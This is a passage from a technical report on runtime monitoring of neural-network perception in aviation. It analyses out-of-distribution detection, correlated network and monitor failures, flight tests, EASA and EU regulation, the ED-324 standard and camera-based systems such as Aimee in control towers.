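|---|---|---|
| Each frame alone | 1,800 | 95% per frame |
| At least three flags in five frames | 8 | 99.9% |
| Five flags in five frames | 0.002 | 77% |

The three-of-five rule reduces false alarms by a factor of more than 200 and improves detection, but adds a half-second delay. However, neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so a false flag in one can recur in the next. Suppose a tenth of the false flags come from persistent causes, such as an unusual shadow that triggers the monitor for as long as it is in view. Then 0.5% of the five-frame groups have flags in every frame, which produces 36 false alarms an hour under either rule. For the strictest rule, that is 16,000 times the figure in the table. Misses can persist too, if an object that the monitor scores as familiar in one frame gets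 a similar score in the next.

The network's own errors can also persist, as in the earlier haze example. Conventional tracking software smooths out isolated errors, but Cima and colleagues point out that it relies on the assumption that errors are uncorrelated over time. Where the network had little training data, as with most OOD inputs, errors tend to occur in runs.

An experiment with runway images shows how quickly false alarms cancel out a monitor's benefit. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* placed three monitors in series around a runway detector. The first compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the approved approach cone, the second checked four simple image properties, and the third examined values inside the network. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in its training data,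 by a strict standard for how closely its box had to match the runway.

Each monitor alone caught about a fifth of the errors. Together they caught 48%, so they mostly found different ones. But they also rejected correct answers on 31% of all images, so the error rate among the images that passed fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The paper concludes that rejecting this many images leaves the system's availability too low for safety-critical use. The monitors were deliberately simple and judged each image separately, so better detectors and filtering over time could improve these figures.

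A monitor can also raise fewer alarms by ignoring harmless errors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) tested how well monitors stop hazardous misperceptions and let benign ones through. The paper's own monitor, which uses fuzzy logic (rules with degrees of truth), reduced the remaining hazard about as much as the other classifiers did, but reduced availability far less.

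### When network and monitor fail together

A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that can produce it. Here the unwanted event is a wrong output that nobody notices. For this to happen, the input must be unfamiliar, the network must get it wrong and the monitor must miss it, so an AND gate joins the three causes and multiplies their probabilities. The middle column of the table assumes that the monitor is as likely to miss an unfamiliar input that the network gets wrong as any other unfamiliar input.

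| | Separate failures | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| The input is unfamiliar | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The network is wrong about it | 50% | 50% |
| The monitor misses an input that fools the network | 5% | 94% |
| A wrong output goes unnoticed | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 21,000 |

Without a monitor, the result would be 1 in 20,000. The monitor barely improves on that figure in the right-hand column, even though its average detection rate over all unfamiliar inputs may look good.

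The network and its monitor can fail together because they often learn from the same data. If no training image shows a solar farm, for example, the network may give it the features of a runway, and a monitor that relies on those features will raise no alarm. The two failures combined by the AND gate are then not independent, because both result from the same gap in the training images.

The 94% comes from the runway experiment. When the researchers added heavy noise to the test images, the detector was wrong on 82% of them, and the monitor built on the detector's internal values caught only 6% of those errors. That monitor examines the boxes the detector draws, so it probably had nothing to examine when the detector missed the runway completely. The monitor that measured image properties caught every error, but only because it rejected every noisy image, including the 18% the detector had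 handled correctly.

A monitor that is independent of the network can also miss most errors. Under one moderate blur, the image-property monitor and the internal monitor each caught about 16% of the detector's errors. Together they caught 29%, almost exactly what two statistically independent monitors would catch.

EASA's guidance on redundancy says that applicants who duplicate a function to make it more reliable should check that "items required to be independent have uncorrelated errors". A developer can run both items on the same labelled images. If each fails on 500 of 10,000 images, about 25 joint failures would be expected if their errors were independent, and 200 would reveal a common weakness. But this check covers only the kinds of image in the test set. By the rule of three, confirming a joint failure rate of at most 1 in 400,000 would also take 1.2 million independent images without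 a joint failure.

Developers can reduce the monitor's dependence on the network by training it on separately collected data, building it without the network's features, or using a sensor that works on a different physical principle. Radar doesn't depend on how an object looks, and a satellite receiver can locate the aircraft on its approach path without an image. However, different sensors can still share a weakness, as cameras and lidar do in dense fog, or send their data to the same faulty computer.

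### A flight test at Cochstedt

Torens and colleagues at Germany's DLR tested a monitor in flight. In their scenario, an air taxi approaches a landing site, and a network searches images from a downward-facing camera for people. If it finds anyone, the air taxi must not land. A small six-rotor drone stood in for the air taxi, and mannequins for the people. In October 2022, the team flew the drone twelve times at Cochstedt, Germany, and recorded 6,993 images.

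The ODD monitor had four sub-monitors, which used navigation data instead of the camera:

| Sub-monitor | Permitted range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 20 to 50 metres above ground | People look smaller from higher up |
| Speed | Up to 10 metres per second | Fast flight blurs images |
| Camera angle | Within 10 degrees of vertical | People look different from the side |
| Geofence | Four overlapping areas of the airfield | Streets and trees would add unfamiliar backgrounds |

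The altitude sub-monitor needed a terrain map as well, because satellite positioning does not give the height above the ground.

A separate OOD monitor computed each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the grey levels are) and share of edges. It fitted a curve to each property's distribution in the training images and flagged values in the sparsely populated tails. It used the Mahalanobis distance to assess all four properties together. A safety switch accepted the network's boxes only if both monitors classified conditions as normal.

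The team deliberately flew some flights outside the ODD, at 80 metres, at 15 metres per second or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. They then labelled 587 randomly chosen images. Across all 587, the network's precision (the share of its boxes that were correct) was 0.74, and its recall (the share of labelled figures it found) was 0.51. On the images inside the ODD, precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.87.

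This improvement came from checking flight conditions, not from detecting unfamiliar images. Its size also depends on how many flights the team chose to make outside the ODD. Even inside the ODD, the network missed 13% of the figures. A drone that hovers for a few seconds gets more chances to find them, but a mannequin that blends into the concrete in one frame may do so in every frame.

For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measure stayed at or below 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 in the comparison flights. A threshold between those values would have separated the two sets of images perfectly. This is good evidence that a simple check can catch this fault, but the flight did not measure how often the check would detect a sharp, well-lit image of something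 unfamiliar, such as a person under an umbrella.

The flights tested the alarm but not the whole path to a safe state, because the team had not connected the monitor to the autopilot. In the proposed design, a warning light comes on when the monitor rejects an image, a counter shows how many it has rejected in the last 30 seconds, and the pilot decides whether to abort. A false sighting of a person usually causes only a diversion or a wait. But if false sightings close several landing sites at once, perhaps because of an attack, the air taxi may run out of alternatives.

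### The EASA and Daedalean design

Cima and colleagues studied a system for detecting other aircraft, including those that do not transmit their position. Software cuts each 12-megapixel image into tiles, a network draws boxes around aircraft, and a conventional tracker joins the boxes into tracks. The tracker shows a new track only after confirming it and can continue a track through frames in which the network misses the aircraft.

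The design includes three kinds of runtime monitor. One checks operating parameters such as altitude, speed and time of day, much like DLR's flight-tested monitor. Another measures image quality both overall and in separate parts of the image, because a dark aircraft can disappear against a dark hillside even when overall brightness is normal. The third is a learned discriminator for deviations the other two do not cover. DLR's monitor had no learned discriminator and measured image quality only over the whole image.

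The two designs also differ in where they place responsibility. At Cochstedt, an external switch controlled whether the network's output was used. Cima and colleagues treat the network, tracker and OOD monitor as one unit that needs a high assurance level, and they don't allow an external safety monitor to lower that level. They also ask developers to quantify how likely the monitor is to miss an unfamiliar input, which is hard to do for the reasons given in the previous sections.

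Their hazard assessment shows what an alarm is worth. It rates the loss of traffic detection on the usual aviation scale, which runs from minor through major and hazardous to catastrophic:

| Use | Another aircraft on a collision course? | With an alarm | Without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to a pilot | No | Minor | Major |
| Advice to a pilot | Yes | Minor | Hazardous |
| Autonomous aircraft | No | Minor | Hazardous |
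| Autonomous aircraft | Yes | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

With a pilot on board, an alarm keeps the failure minor even when another aircraft is approaching, because the pilot can look for it through the window. The assessment assumes that pilots are ready to search for traffic when they receive an alarm, and that having the system does not make them less alert.

### When a person can take over

Research on human attention gives reason to doubt the second assumption. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its rare double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. A person who supervises a reliable network has a similar task, with signals that may be days apart. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed later research and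 found that both novices and experts rely too much on automation and that simple practice does not correct this.

An alarm removes the need to watch constantly, but the person still has to understand the situation and act. In a driving simulator study, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over after a non-urgent request. At 20 metres per second, a car covers more than 500 metres in the longest of those times. People react faster in an emergency, but a design has to allow for slow drivers as well as average ones.

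False alarms make the problem worse. Nobody can respond to 1,800 an hour. Even the three-of-five rule would produce about 90 false alarms for every unfamiliar object, on the optimistic assumption that errors are independent, and drivers would soon learn to dismiss them. Raising the threshold makes the alarms more credible, but the system then misses more unfamiliar inputs, which the driver has to notice without help.

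EASA considers systems that could create over-reliance unacceptable in aviation, and it asks applicants to assess whether users might lose their skills. It also asks that the system explain what has failed and how the failure affects its output. These design requirements alone do not keep a pilot alert. Giving people an independent source of information helps more. In DLR's design, the pilot always sees the camera image and can look for people in it, whereas a pilot who saw only the words "landing site clear" would have nothing to check that message against.

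A person is a workable fallback when the alarm comes early enough, false alarms are rare, and the person can judge the case without the network. Referring a case to a hospital clinician can meet these conditions more easily than handing control to a driver at speed. If software that moves urgent X-rays up the queue abstains on an unfamiliar scan, a radiologist can read it in its normal turn. This allows minutes or hours for the response, although the scan may wait longer if the software moves many others ahead of it.

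## Rules for machine learning in air traffic management

Before a control tower can use a runway camera with a neural network, the organisation that runs the tower must show that the whole system is safe, including the network, its monitor, the fallback and the controllers' procedures. The European Union's binding rules for such changes cover all air traffic equipment and contain nothing specific about unfamiliar inputs. EASA's concept paper addresses these inputs, but only as guidance, which EASA is now turning into regulation.

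### Approving a change at the tower

Regulation (EU) 2017/373 governs organisations that provide air traffic management and air navigation services. It applies to their "functional system", which means the people, procedures and equipment that together deliver a service. Adding a neural network to a runway camera changes this system, so the provider must notify its supervising authority and prepare an argument that the change is safe. The authority decides whether to review the change based on how severe the consequences could be and how likely the argument is to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider. The argument for a tower's first neural network would probably be unfamiliar. If the authority reviews the change, the provider must wait for approval.

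The content of the argument depends on the provider's role. An air traffic services provider, the company that employs the controllers, carries out a safety assessment. It sets safety criteria, compares the estimated risks with them while allowing for uncertainty, and specifies what it will monitor in service to show that the criteria still hold. A firm that only sells processed camera pictures to towers can't control what the controllers do with them, so it carries out a narrower "safety support assessment". In EASA's summary, the firm must show that the changed system will behave "only as specified in the specified context".

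That wording is hard to satisfy with a perception network. If the camera software labels a drone "vehicle", it does something nobody specified. The supplier can narrow the context to one airport, in daylight, without snow or drones, but the tower then needs another way to handle snow and drones.

Regulation 2023/1768 covers the certification and declaration of air traffic management equipment, and Regulation 2023/1769 covers the approval of organisations that design or produce it, as EASA's *Regular update of the AMC and GM associated with the conformity assessment* (2025) explains. EASA certifies equipment that air traffic control uses to separate aircraft or prevent collisions. For less critical equipment, a declaration or statement of compliance can be enough. Software that warns controllers of a vehicle on the runway would probably need a certificate, but a camera that counts parked aircraft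 for the airport's planners probably would not.

An air traffic service provider that installs a certified camera still has to assess the change to its own functional system. Airports using the same camera can have different buildings, vehicles and weather in view.

### Software assurance levels

Air traffic software is assigned a software assurance level (SWAL), from SWAL 1, the most demanding, to SWAL 4. Under EUROCAE's standard ED-153, the level depends on how severe the effect of a software failure could be and how likely the failure is to lead to that effect. If controllers can see the whole runway and use the camera software as a second check, a vehicle that the software misses leads to a collision only if the controllers and other safeguards miss it too. If controllers depend on the software at night, fewer safeguards remain, and the same software could need a stricter level.

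EASA will initially accept only machine-learning components that need neither SWAL 1 nor SWAL 2, because there is little operational experience with its guidance and some of the hardest objectives for critical systems still have no agreed means of compliance. Engineers can often reduce the work by giving part of a system a lower assurance level if another part protects against its failures, but EASA does not allow this inside a machine-learning component. Separate components can still have different levels if the safety analysis supports this.

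The runway camera's developer therefore has to design the system so that a wrong output is unlikely to cause a serious accident. This requirement may be the concept paper's strongest protection against unfamiliar inputs, because it still works when the OOD detector misses one.

EASA also classifies each system by how much it does for the human user. Software that outlines aircraft on the controller's screen is Level 1A, and software that recommends stopping a departure is Level 1B. Software that switches on the red stop lights at a runway entrance by itself, but lets the controller override it, is Level 2A. A system's highest-level capability determines its level, even if controllers rarely use it. The AI level and the assurance level together determine which EASA objectives apply and how thoroughly the developer has to meet them.

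### What the concept paper requires for unfamiliar input

EASA's anticipated means of compliance (MOC) are suggested methods for meeting many of its objectives. MOC SA-01-3 lists three mitigations for inputs outside the network's ODD or the whole system's OD. Developers can combine them.

The developer can monitor the boundaries, for example with a visibility sensor that reports when fog at the runway camera is thicker than the ODD allows. The machine-learning component can also include functions that keep delivering the intended result outside the ODD, such as an infrared camera with conventional software that outlines warm moving objects. If conditions are also outside the OD, the system needs functions that keep the operation safe. It could remove the outlines and alert the controller, who would return to the tower's procedures for working without the tool.

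EASA acknowledges that monitoring these boundaries is much harder for images than for tables of numbers, and suggests an OOD discriminator of the kind it studied with Daedalean. However, MOC SA-01-3 sets no minimum detection rate, so two developers could both follow this suggestion even if one's discriminator catches most unfamiliar images and the other's catches very few.

The MOC also doesn't directly cover an image that meets the written ODD but looks unlike the training data, such as a new type of snow plough on a clear day. EASA treats this as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and separates it from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness such as sensor noise. The developer has to list and classify the sources of both. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, so EASA deals with it through learning assurance before approval. The developer therefore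 has to find cases like the snow plough in advance, using the coverage methods described earlier, which have limits for images.

Further objectives apply once the system is running. The table pairs each with something the camera's developer could do to meet it.

| Objective | What EASA asks for | Example for a runway camera |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs are within the ODD, in both range and distribution | Check visibility, time and brightness against their limits, and compute an OOD score for each image |
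| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs are within the performance limits | Compare the aircraft found with those on the ground radar, and reject an outline that jumps 200 metres between frames |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence in the outputs is high enough | Mark outlines as doubtful when their confidence falls below a limit |
| EXP-08 | Include the results of these monitors in the recorded data | Store scores and alarms together with the images |
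| SA-02 | Identify the data needed for safety checks in service | Keep near misses, controllers' corrections and a sample of ordinary images |
| SA-03 | Define metrics, targets, thresholds and evaluation periods | Track the share of vehicles missed in each season and type of weather |

EXP-05 includes the distribution of inputs, so it covers some of what MOC SA-01-3 omits. The new snow plough doesn't violate any limit on weather or brightness, but a good out-of-distribution detector might flag it.

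EXP-06 is harder to meet because nobody labels the images while the system is running. Ground radar offers a partial check, but it may miss small objects. EXP-07 depends on EXP-04, which requires the system to indicate how confident it is in its output, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty. A network can be confident in its output for an image of a drone, so the confidence check can't replace the input check in EXP-05.

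### Checking the camera after approval

SA-02 and SA-03 require the developer to prepare for drift before the system enters service. EASA wants the recorded data to show whether safety margins are shrinking and whether the assumptions about the ODD still hold. But if the camera system saves images only when the network finds something, the data will omit vehicles that the network misses. A random sample of scenes in which the network found nothing would reveal some of these errors.

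Suppose 200 vehicles cross the runway each day, ground radar records all of them, and the network may miss at most one in 1,000. By the rule of three, the provider needs 3,000 independent crossings without a miss to confirm this target at 95% confidence, so the evaluation period must last at least 15 days. Three days of snow provide only 600 crossings, which, even without a miss, would confirm only a miss rate of at most one in 200. The provider could combine snowy days from a whole winter or from several airports, but combining airports assumes that the network performs equally well in snow at each of them.

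EASA distinguishes three uses of recordings. The tower's operator needs them to manage safety from day to day, the developer needs them to detect drift, and accident investigators need them to reconstruct events. One recorder can serve more than one use, but the developer needs access to images that the tower holds, so the two organisations have to agree on access before the camera goes into service.

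For aircraft, EASA suggests implementing SA-03 through the existing process for scheduling recurrent checks. It says that specific guidance for other domains, including air traffic management, still has to be developed. Regulation 2017/373 already requires providers to define monitoring criteria, so a tower has a legal framework for these checks but no agreed way to choose a threshold for drift in camera images.

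A developer that modifies or reuses a network can sometimes rely on evidence from the earlier project. According to EASA's table of such cases, however, the confidence, monitoring and recording objectives (EXP-04 to EXP-09) still apply in every case. A developer that adapts the camera software for another airport should therefore expect to show again that the monitors work there.

### How the AI Act reaches aviation

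The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, but these apply to aviation mainly through aviation law. Article 108 amends the basic aviation regulation, 2018/1139. When the European Commission adopts certain aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components, it must now take into account the Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and robustness (Chapter III, Section 2). The camera's developer will therefore find most of these requirements in rules that EASA has drafted.

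EASA is preparing the rules under task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide it into four parts: a general framework, generic methods and guidance for complying with the framework, changes to the rules of the domains in Article 108, and changes for other domains such as aerodromes. EASA intends to amend several regulations, including 2017/373, 2023/1768 and 2023/1769.

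A camera's legal position can depend on who uses it, because Article 108 includes air traffic management but not aerodromes. A camera that helps controllers detect vehicles is air traffic equipment, whereas one that the airport uses to find debris is more likely to count as aerodrome equipment. Waller lists debris detection under aerodromes in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. EASA plans to cover both types of equipment, though the Act requires this only for air traffic equipment.

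The first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. It is generic, so it doesn't by itself specify what a tower operator must submit for a new camera. A second notice is to apply the framework to each domain's rules. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (2025).

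In a September 2026 paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed the first notice among its recent work but no second one. That same week, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA was moving towards domain-specific requirements. The terms of reference base the whole task on Issue 02 of the concept paper, so the objectives in Issue 02 remain the best available guide to what a tower will have to show.

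### What has changed since Issue 02

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules or knowledge) and Level 3 systems (which work with little or no human supervision). None of these additions is essential for a neural network that outlines aircraft in camera images for a controller, because developers usually train such networks on labelled images and a person makes the decisions.

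EASA has not announced any change to the SWAL limit or to the provisions on unfamiliar input. Its announcement of the draft mentions neither, and its comments on NPA 2025-07 suggest that both will remain. In *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale article on the notice, EASA says the proposed framework initially limits how critical an AI system may be and doesn't allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. Developers have to retrain them offline and introduce each new version through a controlled change. EASA adds that the proposals address how systems behave when they receive data outside the intended operational domain.

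An anonymous blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that proposed Issue 03 would nonetheless let an EASA board lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably made operations safer overall (a "net safety benefit"). This would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and the level could not fall below a set minimum.

If the final version combined this credit with the present limit, a runway camera that needed SWAL 2 might become acceptable at SWAL 3. There is a good argument for this, since a camera that prevents many runway collisions but occasionally misses a vehicle may save lives compared with having no camera. But the developer would estimate the benefit from conditions that towers have already recorded, and the estimate could be far too high for other conditions.

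mefby also describes "shadow operations", in which a system runs in the real environment to gather data. At a tower, the network could process live images for a whole winter without controllers acting on its output. This would expose it to the airport's real snow, vehicles and lighting, and people could label its errors before anyone depended on it. Even a full winter might not include a rare object such as a drone on the runway.

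### The industry standard

EASA's objectives describe what a developer must demonstrate, while ED-324 / ARP6983, the joint standard from EUROCAE and SAE International, is meant to provide an accepted development process. The standard's first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled data and do not change in service, a scope that includes the runway camera's network.

In slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE explain the standard's central concept, the machine-learning constituent. It consists of one or more models and the data processing they need. Developers treat it as a single unit for assurance, while the rest of the system continues to follow existing standards. For the camera, the constituent could include the network and the software that crops and brightens each image. Treating these as one unit helps with unfamiliar inputs, because a change in image processing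 can make every image differ from the training data even if the network's weights stay the same.

The draft also sets a limit on criticality, which differs from EASA's limit for ground systems. The table includes the assurance levels (AL) of ED-109A, another standard for air traffic software.

| Most demanding level allowed | Aircraft | Ground, SWAL scale | Ground, AL scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 02 | DAL C | SWAL 3 | AL 4 |
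| ED-324 / ARP6983, draft of August 2025 | DAL C | SWAL 2 | AL 3 |

The draft standard and EASA set the same limit for aircraft, but the draft standard's limit for ground systems is one level higher. A developer could therefore follow the draft standard for a SWAL 2 camera and still have EASA refuse the application.

SAE International and EUROCAE state that a deployed model is software and is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. This fits a frozen network, whose calculations don't change, but its error rate can still change if the airport buys new vehicles or paints new markings. Qualification under the old conditions would then no longer be good evidence of safety, and the provider would need in-service checks like those in SA-03 to detect the change.

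The first issue also leaves out human factors and information security, so it does not cover how a controller should respond to an OOD alarm or how to protect against someone deliberately manipulating the camera's images. EUROCAE lists separate reports on both subjects, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

EUROCAE lists the standard itself as a draft. It has the same target date, after missing an earlier target of June 2026. SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. The supporting information and the report on use cases are not due until June 2027, so a developer who starts when the standard appears may have to apply it for six months without them.

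### The United States and the United Kingdom

The US Federal Aviation Administration published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. Like EASA, the FAA favours gradual introduction, starting where the risk is low, and plans to use industry standards. The roadmap sets out principles and planned work but has no counterpart to EASA's numbered objectives for monitoring the ODD, so it gives the developer of a runway camera less detail about what evidence to prepare.

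The FAA's role is also different because it both regulates aviation and operates most of the country's air traffic control, so it would often be the customer for such a camera as well as the authority that oversees its safety. A common standard could still reduce duplicated work for developers who sell in both markets. SAE International and EUROCAE presented the draft at an FAA technical meeting in August 2025.

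The United Kingdom left EASA at the end of 2020 and has kept its own version of Regulation 2017/373. The UK Civil Aviation Authority has reproduced EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) in a consultation document. The EASA text is a special condition, an extra requirement that an authority can apply when existing certification rules don't cover a new kind of design. It requires applicants to comply with every applicable objective in the technical chapter of EASA's concept paper.

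A special condition can make EASA's guidance binding for a particular aircraft project. But it concerns airworthiness, so it doesn't determine what the operator of a British tower has to show for a camera on the ground. The operator still has to make a safety argument under the general rules for changes to its functional system, and could voluntarily use EASA's objectives to structure that argument.

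### Opaque systems and missing methods

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues in Halldale's article that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses, including air traffic control, if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions ("black box" systems). It wants humans to remain the only decision-makers and AI to meet the same standards as any other system. It also warns that an AI system may stop answering at the limits of its operational design domain (ODD), or give an invented answer without telling the user.

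If "understand" means that engineers must be able to explain how each part of a network contributes to its answer, the requirement would exclude almost every perception network. EASA concedes that learning assurance may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough, so it asks developers for additional explanations, such as images that highlight which pixels influenced an output. These explanations could reveal that the camera network recognises vehicles partly by their flashing lights and might miss one whose lights are off, but they cover only the cases that someone examines.

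The association's demand is easier to satisfy if it is read more loosely. Developers can record inputs, outputs and alarms so that investigators can trace what happened, and they can warn controllers when conditions leave the ODD. These measures address the complaint about undisclosed limits only for limits that the monitor detects.

Developers have objectives to meet but few agreed methods for meeting them. Werner and colleagues had to devise their own procedure for specifying an operational design domain (ODD), and EASA cites the lack of means of compliance as a reason for its software assurance level (SWAL) limit. The problem is especially clear for tower cameras, because neither of the two worked examples for air traffic management in EASA's Issue 02 involves interpreting images. One predicts how fast aircraft climb or descend, and the other helps controllers space arriving aircraft.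 The closest detailed example is the camera-based landing aid, which falls under the rules for aircraft.

EASA answers both objections by saying that the effort of assurance should be proportionate to the safety risk and to how far people rely on the system. The same principle applies to AI tools that approved organisations use. Suppose a developer uses one AI model to label the tower images that will test another. If people independently check every label, the labelling tool may need no qualification. If nobody checks them, the developer should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk, because an error shared by both models could make the tested model look more accurate than it is.

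Proportionality lets developers of simple, low-risk applications proceed before researchers have solved the harder problems. It helps less with a camera at SWAL 3, whose developer still needs to show that the OOD monitor works well enough, with no agreed target for the detection rate. Controllers can also come to rely on the camera more after approval. They may first use the outlines as a second check and later begin to trust a screen that looks empty, especially at night. The original assurance level may then be too low even though the software hasn't changed, so the provider should monitor how controllers use the camera as well as how often the network is wrong.

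## Camera-based perception in control towers

A digital tower replaces or supplements the view from the tower windows with cameras and screens. A perception network can process the same images, for example to draw boxes around aircraft and vehicles, check that a landed aircraft has left the runway, or look for drones and debris. Controllers already use the cameras to manage live traffic at several airports. The networks are mostly optional aids or still on trial. An authority that approves a camera system has not necessarily approved using a network to confirm that the runway is clear.

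### What authorities have approved

Europe has had digital towers for years. The largest remote centre, in Norway, manages more than a dozen airfields, according to AIN's *First Digital Towers in U.S. Now Online, More Approved* (2026). The United States followed in November 2026, when the FAA announced that towers at Bartow in Florida and Kenai in Alaska were in service. Two months earlier, the FAA had issued its first system design approval, to the Austrian company Frequentis, according to Ryan's *Digital Towers Operational at Two Airports* (2026). The approval initially covers single-runway airports in Class D airspace, the controlled airspace around smaller airports with a tower.

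To obtain such an approval, a manufacturer submits its design and the FAA evaluates it at a technical centre in New Jersey, as the FAA's *Digital Tower (DT) Systems* describes. Years of live service don't replace this evaluation. A remote tower at Leesburg, Virginia, began controlling traffic in 2018, and the FAA found it operationally viable in 2021. But the FAA ended the programme in June 2023, after the developer, Saab, withdrew from the approval process.

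The equipment Ryan describes (cameras, displays, microphones and aircraft identification tags) gives controllers more to see and hear, and none of it needs a neural network. Searidge Technologies, a Canadian company, is a less clear case. *Innovation in air traffic control* (James, 2026) reports that regulators have certified the company's digital towers at Hamad in Qatar and Vigo in Spain, and that most of its products include its AI system, Aimee. These certifications do not show that regulators accept Aimee as the only check on anything, since a regulator can certify a tower that contains Aimee as an aid.

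### The runway check at Heathrow

Heathrow's control tower is 87 metres tall, so low cloud can surround it without reaching the runways. Controllers then have to confirm by radar that each aircraft has left the runway, and the airport loses 20% of its landing capacity. NATS, the air traffic company that owns Searidge, set up a laboratory in the tower in 2018 to test a remedy. It invested £2.5 million and installed 20 ultra-high-definition cameras, Airport Technology reports. Aimee tracks the landing aircraft in the images and alerts the controller when the runway is clear, and the controller decides whether the next aircraft may land.

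The task suits a perception network well. The cameras are below the cloud, so the images can be sharp even when the controllers can see nothing. The task is also narrow. In *The Art of Intelligence in Digital Towers*, Rueckert, a Searidge vice president, explains that Aimee has learned to recognise when all extremities of an aircraft have left the runway. However, a network that detects only this could be right about the aircraft and still give no warning of a van behind it that is still on the runway.

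NATS planned to study more than 50,000 arrivals and present the findings to the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). Min's *One of the world's busiest airports is piloting using AI to assist* reports that NATS had tested Aimee on over 40,000 flights by November 2024. The error rates do not appear to be public. If Aimee never wrongly reported a clear runway in 50,000 independent arrivals, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about one wrong report per 16,700 arrivals. Heathrow has roughly 240,000 landings a year, so if controllers used Aimee for all of them, this bound would still allow about 14 wrong reports a year.

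Aimee checks the aircraft's position 28 times a second, but checks of the same arrival are too similar to count as separate trials. The conditions during each arrival matter more. If one arrival in 20 took place in low cloud, the study would contain 2,500 such arrivals, which would support a bound of only one in 830 for the weather in which controllers need the tool. Colin Rigby of Keele University similarly told Min that the training data probably show routine operations, whereas controllers most need help when something is going wrong.

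NATS also wants to use cameras when the tower is unavailable. Since 2009, Heathrow has had a windowless backup room that can handle about 70% of normal capacity. NATS (2023) expected to open a replacement in 2025, but Min describes a later plan for a fully operational digital contingency tower by 2027. Controllers there would have no direct view of the runway to check the screens against.

### Aprons, drones and debris

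Other airports use cameras for less critical tasks. Manchester's system covers 28 parking stands and four taxi lanes at Terminal 2 with two panoramic arrays of 4K cameras, and overlays radar data on the pictures. Airport Technology reported that it should be operational by 2026 and that NATS might add Aimee later, for example to monitor how crews prepare parked aircraft for departure. In spring 2026, James said the deployment was in its early stages. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* reports that Aimee has helped manage ground traffic and aircraft clearance in tests at Singapore Changi, but gives no error rates.

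Drones and debris are harder to detect because they are small. If a 4K camera spreads 3,840 pixels across 30 degrees, a five-metre vehicle 1,500 metres away is about 24 pixels long, but a piece of debris 30 centimetres wide at the same distance covers only one or two pixels. A zoom camera would show the debris in more detail, but only if an operator or another system had already pointed the camera at it. Software that looks for movement also misses debris because it lies still.

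### A standard for clear daylight

The main industry standard for these cameras is ED-240. EUROCAE's *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standard for Remote Tower Optical Systems* (2018) sets requirements for the camera picture and for optional software that draws boxes around moving objects. It leaves open whether that software is a neural network or something simpler. The 2018 edition treats the two functions quite differently:

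| | Camera picture | Tracking boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The provider lists what controllers must detect or recognise, and how far away | The provider lists what needs a box, and from what distance |
| Delay | At most 1 second | Controllers judge whether boxes appear soon enough |
| Errors | The provider checks that lost data do not impair the service | The provider sets how often boxes may disappear; controllers judge the false ones |
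| Warning of a failure | Within 2 seconds for the video and 10 seconds for other parts | No limit |

In one of the EUROCAE standard's examples, the box around a light aircraft on the runway may disappear for up to three seconds once a minute. EUROCAE acknowledges that image processing can come close to 100% success with specially marked objects in a controlled environment, but calls this "infeasible with normal objects in real-world conditions".

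All these requirements apply to one reference condition, daylight with visibility of at least 20 kilometres, and the 2018 edition sets none for fog or night. EUROCAE chose the least challenging conditions, reasoning that a system that fails in them will probably fail in others too. However, a system that passes on a clear day may be useless in fog. In EUROCAE's example from night operations, the software detects only the bright lights of a departing aircraft, treats them as several small objects and draws a box that doesn't enclose the aircraft.

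The tests also cover little unusual traffic. Controllers judge false boxes by watching a recording representative of a typical working day in the reference conditions. But EUROCAE wants the provider to validate the picture in the actual operating environment, so a careful provider could add fog, darkness and rare vehicles to its own tests.

The software must also remove the box around an object once a set time has passed since it last detected the object moving. A vehicle that breaks down on the runway could therefore lose its box while it is still there. The provider chooses the time and can set it separately for each area, so it could choose a much longer time for the runway than for a car park.

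The current edition, which EUROCAE published in July 2023, also covers recording, playback and the use of data from other sensors. Tracking remains optional.

### Research on reliability and certification

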